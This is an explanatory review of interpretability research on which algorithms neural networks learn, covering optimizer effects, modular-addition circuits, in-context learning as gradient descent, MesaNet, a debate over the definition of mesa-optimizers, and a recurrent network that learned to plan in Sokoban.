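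Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language models tend to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar best combines simplicity with fit to the data. They tested this on a simpler verb-agreement task and found that the two were correlated.

Other results show how hard it would be to predict with confidence which rule a network will learn. Even with the same architecture, data and objective, some random starts led to perfect hierarchical generalization and others didn't. The researchers also removed different sets of attention heads from a single network and found parts that followed each rule. Once formed, both parts persisted during training, even when the network as a whole mostly followed one rule.

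### Heads that learn together

A network can also learn something different when only the optimizer changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a fast optimizer that some developers now use to train large language models. The gradient of a weight matrix is usually much larger in some directions than in others. Muon makes its step about equally large in every direction where the gradient isn't zero, so the network no longer has to learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones.

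In linear attention with rank-one heads, gradient descent from small weights learns one head at a time, as saddle-to-saddle theory describes. Dragutinović and colleagues prove that a simplified Muon, without momentum, trains all the heads at once. With very long contexts, Muon takes time proportional to λ^(−1/3) to learn a direction with variance λ, so a direction with variance 0.1 takes about 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4. Under gradient descent with equal-sized heads, it takes 16 times as long. The proof assumes one head per direction and starting weights already aligned with those directions.

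In this setting, training with either optimizer ends at the same preconditioned gradient step, so the choice of optimizer affects only the algorithms learned along the way. In a two-layer softmax transformer, the choice also affected the final result. The task was to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip, so a skip of −2 gives 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. Training included skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2.

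The transformer trained with SGD predicted the skip of −2 nearly as well as the skip of 2, but the one trained with Muon predicted the skip of −2 poorly. The SGD version relied more on one head and had weights close to low rank, while the Muon version used its heads more evenly. Dragutinović and colleagues think Muon learned the skips more separately and so missed the structure they share. Follow-up tests fit this explanation, since imposing an order on how the weights were learned helped Muon, but imposing an order on the data didn't.

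Predicting whether SGD or Muon will find the better algorithm requires knowing the relative strength of the patterns in the data. In another experiment, images of handwritten digits also contained a single pixel whose position indicated the digit. SGD was better than Muon at learning to recognise the digits themselves when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright, because SGD concentrated on the strongest feature, which was then the pixel.

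### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-known case of one task with several learned solutions. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles and then combined them by one of two methods, the Clock or the Pizza.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock method adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. This requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers together, which attention can do. The Pizza method instead takes the midpoint of the two positions, which lies in the direction of 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. Apart from averaging, this needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

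The methods give different scores to a possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers in the simplest arrangement. The additional factor in the Pizza score makes it weak when a and b are nearly opposite each other, since their midpoint is then near the centre. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%.

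To move between the methods, they replaced each attention matrix with a mixture:

α × (learned attention) + (1 − α) × (constant attention)

Networks with a low α tended to learn the Pizza and those with a high α the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks the transition came at a higher α, perhaps because width adds more to the linear layers than to attention. These results support the closeness hypothesis, since weakening the component that multiplies favoured the method that doesn't need it. However, changing α alters the architecture slightly, unlike varying only the data or the optimizer.

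Two later papers dispute that these are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both as versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, a number's remainders determine the number within a certain range. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A network can do something similar with waves of different frequencies, each narrowing the answer to a group of numbers. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern.

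Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They examined groups of neurons that share a frequency, including those in the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In both networks, the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention formed nearly the same flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

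The two papers answer the question at different levels. The Clock and the Pizza could still be separate implementations of a shared template, whereas a shared disc suggests that the networks differ less inside than Zhong and colleagues thought. The disc is good evidence against the original description of the Clock, but it doesn't remove the differences Zhong and colleagues measured between the networks' outputs. The score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between a and b in one of their example networks and only weakly in the other.

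Architecture still mattered in this later work. When a network without attention received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, the disc became a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes four dimensions to represent. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) moved layer normalization to different places in a one-layer transformer. Their main variants learned to generalize at very different speeds, but all ended with wave patterns in their embeddings, which aren't enough to tell whether the variants combined the numbers in the same way.

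### Can the menu be wrong?

A defender of the closeness hypothesis could reply that architecture limits which algorithms a network can learn, while data, objective and optimizer determine which of those it does learn. If the limit is simply what the architecture can express, this claim can't be false, because no trained network can run an algorithm that its architecture can't express. But it also predicts very little, because the same transformer can express induction, positional shortcuts and retrieval from memory, along with countless algorithms that nobody has found in a trained network.

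The reply can be tested if the possible algorithms are put in a short list before training, but such lists have been wrong. Before Zhong and colleagues trained their networks, the known method for modular addition in transformers was the Clock. They discovered the Pizza by examining networks that didn't fit the Clock. Even a list with both methods would have been too short, since only about 34% of their successful one-layer transformers had embeddings that met their test for circles. They left the others largely unexplained.

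The algorithms a network can learn depend on the data as well as the architecture. A transformer that can memorize 50 Markov chains may be unable to memorize 5,000, so adding chains can rule out retrieval even when the architecture stays the same. A useful explanation would have to identify the candidate algorithms, specify what each one requires on the particular data, and predict which conditions favour each.

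Ye and colleagues come closest to this. They identify a path-following algorithm and a neighbour-counting rule, and use the network's depth to determine which graphs favour each. Their theory would have been wrong if two-layer networks had still failed on separate chains after the researchers removed the graphs beyond nine steps. However, their analysis of training assumes a form of gradient descent, and Muon's behaviour on the circle task is a good reason to check whether the same cutoff works with other optimizers.

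## Do language models run gradient descent or other optimizers internally?

The clearest cases of internal gradient descent come from small networks trained on regression problems. Language models train on text, but they can also learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt. The results from small networks don't establish whether language models do this by anything like gradient descent.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) distinguished two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some setting of a transformer's weights runs gradient descent on the examples. The second is that models pretrained on ordinary text do this for any well-defined task. The constructions and toy experiments support only the first. Shen and colleagues tested the second, mainly on LLaMA-7B, an early open language model with 7 billion weights.

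Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. When researchers showed LLaMA eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied considerably. When they instead fine-tuned the model, training its weights further on the same articles, the probabilities varied much less, even with optimizers that process examples in sequence. So LLaMA doesn't run plain gradient descent on an unordered set of examples. But each token in LLaMA can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model's representation of an example depends on what came before it, and a layer that took an exact gradient step on those representations would also give order-dependent answers.

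Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA's outputs when it had up to eight examples in its prompt with its outputs after fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten most likely next tokens differed more between these two conditions than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning only one layer's value matrix, where the constructions suggest an implicit model might be, didn't close the gap. However, versions of LLaMA fine-tuned by gradient descent with different learning rates and training lengths also shared few of their top ten tokens with each other. We therefore can't conclude from low overlap that two sets of outputs come from different algorithms.

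They also pointed out that at LLaMA's size, the hand-set weights for a gradient step would leave more than 99.99% of the key and query entries at zero, whereas LLaMA's matrices are much less sparse. This is also weak evidence, because rotating the keys and queries together fills in many of the zeros without changing any attention score.

### A similarity that untrained networks share

The main evidence for the second claim came from Dai and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that putting examples in a language model's prompt changed its attention outputs in similar ways to fine-tuning it on the same examples. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found that this measurement was flawed because Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before subtracting the original output.

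Suppose the original output has length 1, and two unrelated changes, each of length √3, are perpendicular to it and to each other. The similarity between the changes should be 0, but scaling raises it to 0.25 because both changes then include part of the original output.

After this correction, the average similarity over six datasets was only 0.10, where 1 means the same direction. Deutch and colleagues also tried networks with random weights, which can't learn from examples in a prompt. These scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. But the trained model scored higher on three of the five when they used a second measure, based on changes in attention scores.

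The network's structure also gives reason to expect a mismatch. When a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier layers, whereas in fine-tuning the update to a layer depends on gradients from later ones. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of gradient descent in which each layer makes its own prediction and learns only from its own error. With this variant, the average similarity rose to 0.17, which is still low.

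This is evidence against the idea that reading examples imitates fine-tuning the whole language model, but we can infer much less from it about whether some layer takes a gradient step on a small model held in its activations, as the toy networks do.

### Context as a change of weights

More recent work has connected prompts with weight changes through an exact identity. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a block made of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network. They proved that the block's output with a context equals its output without the context after a particular change to the feed-forward weights:

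change in W = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / |a|²

W is the first feed-forward matrix, a is attention's output without the context, and a_C is its output with the context. If these are single numbers, with W = 3, a = 2 and a_C = 5, the block computes 3 × 5 = 15 with the context. Without the context, it would compute the same result if W were 7.5, since 7.5 × 2 = 15. The context has the same effect as raising the weight by 4.5.

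Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of such changes. Dherin and colleagues show that this sequence has the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that every sequence of changes does. For example, if a weight W rises by 4.5, one can define the loss as −4.5 × W. The gradient of this loss is −4.5, so a gradient descent step of size one raises W by 4.5.

The identity therefore doesn't show that the model is minimizing a loss. The loss is derived from the change, so it can't explain why the change happened. Each new token can require a different loss, none of these losses has a minimum unless it is constant, and lowering them needn't improve any prediction. If a misleading context had moved attention's output from 2 to −1, the equivalent weight would be −1.5, and the change could still be written as gradient descent using the same algebra. The identity also holds for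 networks with random weights and for prompts that contain no task.

Dherin and colleagues offer better evidence. In their experiment, these implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes from fine-tuning. But their transformer was trained on linear regression, so the experiment doesn't show the same for language models.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the identity to the components of current language models. The researchers tested it on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion weights, with a prompt asking for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. With altered weights and no prompt, the models gave nearly the same output probabilities as the originals with the prompt. But the researchers had to find the alterations by first running the original model with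 the prompt and recording every layer's output, and they had to repeat this for each new token. Infinitely many other alterations would also have worked. The altered weights reproduce the prompt's effect but don't show how the model computed it.

Even when designers build a gradient step into a layer, the step may help for some reason other than lowering a loss. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* studies layers containing a small inner network that trains on keys and values while the layer processes its input. The researchers reversed the sign of this inner training, so that it made the fit worse, and retrained the whole model from scratch. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. The surrounding weights can compensate for the reversal by learning to flip the sign of the values. The layer needs the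 weighted sum that the update produces, whether or not the update improves the inner network's fit.

*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) tests pretrained language models on prompts in which every example has a score. A policy gradient method makes outputs more likely in proportion to their reward. Kaneko and Baldwin constructed attention weights that combine examples in a similar way, though the correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. In several language models, attention to an example correlated strongly with its score, and the outputs shifted towards the high-scoring examples. This evidence is consistent with policy gradient, but a model that had learned from ordinary text to imitate whatever has a good rating would probably behave in the same way.

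### Learning to fit a model by predicting sequences

Shen and colleagues also objected that the toy networks had been trained directly to learn from labelled examples. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language modelling by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence, though the items were lists of numbers instead of words. In the simplest sequences, a hidden matrix, different for each sequence, turned each item into the next. To predict well, a network therefore has to estimate the matrix from the items it has seen so far.

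A single linear attention layer, given each item together with its predecessor, learned to take one gradient step on the squared error from a starting guess for the matrix, which it also learned. In a six-layer version, the researchers could describe each head with 16 numbers instead of 3,200 while losing almost no accuracy, but the resulting formula was hard to interpret, so they turned to linear probes. The probes could predict the next item more accurately from later layers, as one would expect in almost any deep network that predicts well. They could also better approximate the current item multiplied by the inverse matrix that least squares requires, a quantity much more specific to the proposed algorithm.

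Standard softmax transformers received the items one at a time. Their first layer learned to join each item to its predecessor, which is the first half of an induction circuit. The later layers didn't seem to carry out the second half, which is to copy whatever followed the closest earlier match. Such copying works badly when the items are long lists, because close matches become rare. When the items were long enough, the researchers could replace the softmax in any one later layer with linear attention with little loss of performance, but the first layer needed its softmax.

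The most convincing evidence may be a mistake that the trained networks made. The researchers gave them regression examples in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The first layer joined every neighbouring pair, so it also treated unrelated pairs, such as y₁ and x₂, as examples. As the number of examples grew, the network's error first rose and then fell. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs produced a similar curve. In a method that used only the genuine pairs, the unrelated pairs could not cause that initial rise.

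These networks learned to fit a model without training on labelled examples, which answers one of Shen and colleagues' objections. But least squares is close to the best method for predicting the linear sequences, so the experiment can't show whether training found it because it suits the architecture or because it predicts well. Ordinary text, unlike these sequences, also doesn't come from a small family of equations with a known best estimator.

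### Building the solver into the layer

If transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, a layer that computes it directly should help. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore designed the mesa-layer, which finds the linear map that best turns the keys seen so far into their values. When keys and values are single numbers, the fitted weight is

w = Σ (value × key) / (Σ key² + λ)

where λ is a small positive constant that keeps the weight from growing too large. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), with λ close to zero, this gives 10/5 = 2. For (1, 2) and (1, 2) it gives 4/2 = 2. Linear attention computes only the numerators, 10 and 4. With longer keys, the division becomes a matrix inversion.

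A two-layer network, with one softmax layer to join neighbouring items and one mesa-layer, outperformed standard seven-layer transformers. This fits the theory that the deeper networks were approximating least squares, but a more powerful layer might have improved performance even if they were computing something else.

The original mesa-layer had to process tokens one after another, which made training slow. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) replaced this calculation with the conjugate gradient method, which solves linear equations by repeatedly improving an estimate and can run for many positions in parallel. They trained models with up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text. On average, the largest MesaNet predicted text about as well as a transformer of the same size and better than other recurrent models. It was worse than the transformer at retrieving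 information from its context, scoring 41.8% on a group of recall tests against the transformer's 52.3%. Recurrent models without a mesa-layer scored at most 40.5%.

MesaNet's predictions seem to depend on how accurately it solves its inner optimization problem. It normally used 30 solver steps, and cutting this number for every head made predictions worse, especially late in a sequence. When each head could stop once its solution was accurate enough, the average fell to about nine steps with no loss in performance. The contrast with the reversed gradient steps is only suggestive, because the MesaNet test changed a trained network without retraining it.

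The designers of MesaNet built an optimizer into the architecture, so MesaNet isn't evidence that training finds optimizers. Training still determines the keys, values and queries, and so which problem the solver receives. The paper describes the objectives as discovered by training, but not the optimizers. The built-in solver puts the architecture almost as close to least squares as possible.

### Does a gradient step make a model a mesa-optimizer?

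*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer, defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* records a dispute over whether the linear attention result meets this definition.

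One commenter, davidad, called it "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another, nostalgebraist, accepted that the layer implements gradient descent on squared error, but objected that it doesn't contain a procedure for taking the gradient of an arbitrary loss. It computes one fixed function, which happens to equal the gradient step for squared error. If that were enough to make the layer an optimizer, nostalgebraist argued, any program would be an optimizer, because one can always invent an objective that its output maximizes.

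A linear attention layer can compute a gradient step on squared error but not on absolute error. Starting from zero weights, a step on squared error adds up yᵢxᵢ over the examples. A step on absolute error adds up sign(yᵢ)xᵢ, where the sign is +1 or −1. The layer can only multiply and add, so no setting of its weights computes the sign of an arbitrary number. Changing the objective to absolute error would therefore require a different architecture.

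In reply, the post's author thought it reasonable to require that the search be retargetable, meaning that it can be pointed at a different objective, but wasn't sure what should count. For example, a circuit might switch between three losses depending on the prompt, or only when someone edits one of its weights. The author suspected there might be no clear cutoff.

Other commenters debated whether a mesa-optimizer's objective must concern the outside world. One pointed out that most worries about mesa-optimizers involve systems that choose outputs for their real-world consequences, and that fitting a line to data is harmless. The post's author answered that a definition restricted to power-seeking systems would exclude the gradient descent that trains neural networks. In a further reply, a commenter agreed that these transformers optimize only for fit to the examples, but thought the result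 still removed one argument against mesa-optimizers, that training is unlikely to favour an internal optimization algorithm at all.

Nostalgebraist's objection seems right for a single layer. The layer doesn't compare candidates or calculate the loss, so it lacks the search and explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. Networks that reduce an error over several layers look more like a search, though their objective may be just as fixed. On this reading, the linear attention result weakens the argument against mesa-optimizers less than the last reply suggests. An algorithm that compares plans would be stronger evidence for them.

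### A recurrent network that learned to plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train a network called a DRC to play it, rewarding good results without showing the network which moves to make. Nobody gave the DRC a model of the game's rules or a search algorithm. The original forum comment suggested that optimizers other than a gradient step could be prohibitively hard for training to find. If so, training shouldn't have produced a planner here.

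The DRC is a recurrent network built from convolutions. It keeps one number per channel for every square of the grid. A small filter updates each square's numbers using those of the square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the grid. The network in these studies has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, expected a planner of this kind to store its plan square by square, because in both the game and the network, what happens on a square depends on nearby squares. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the activations at only one square did nearly as well as probes also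 given those at the eight surrounding squares, so the network did store this information locally.

The decoded plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and many parts developed at once. The network also abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues changed the stored plans, the agent's behaviour changed to match, which shows that the network used them.

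In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process to the weights of a similar network. They found that 59 of its 96 channels store parts of a path, most of them for a particular direction of movement. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square should move right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

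The planning method works roughly as follows:

1. Filters detect the boxes and targets and mark a few squares next to them as the beginnings of paths.
2. Other filters extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some continue in a straight line, and weaker ones turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters carry these values back along the path, which erases its last few squares and lets another route develop.
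4. If two directions compete at the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.

The architecture supplies nearly every operation in this method. A filter that covers neighbouring squares can shift a value by one square, which matches a single move in Sokoban. The recurrence repeats the shift, so the network needs only one set of weights for paths of many lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to get an agent trained on 10-by-10 grids to solve a 40-by-40 level, by multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found the path-extending filters and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different random starts.

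These results refute the negative half of the hypothesis if it means that training can hardly ever find an optimizer other than a gradient step. They are compatible with a narrower version, in which training can find only optimizers that are short combinations of the architecture's own operations. The DRC has a loop, which a single pass through a transformer lacks, so its success doesn't contradict the forum post's argument that loops are hard to build in a transformer.

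The narrower version isn't well supported either, because in Sokoban, as in the network, squares directly affect only nearby squares. A planner that spreads paths from square to square suits the game, so other architectures might learn one too. To tell whether the game or the architecture is responsible, researchers would need a puzzle in which distant squares affect each other directly, or a network whose operations don't follow the grid. Bush and colleagues used the structure of the game and the network to predict where the plan would be stored, but they didn't predict the search method, which they identified by watching it run.

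Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. The term fits it better than it fits a linear attention layer, since the network develops alternative paths and chooses between them. It is less clear whether the network represents its objective explicitly. They interpret the path activations as something like estimates of how good each move is, but the activations don't measure a path's length, even though the training reward subtracted 0.1 points for every move. The network usually chooses short paths because its filters extend all paths at a similar speed, so a short one connects its box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.
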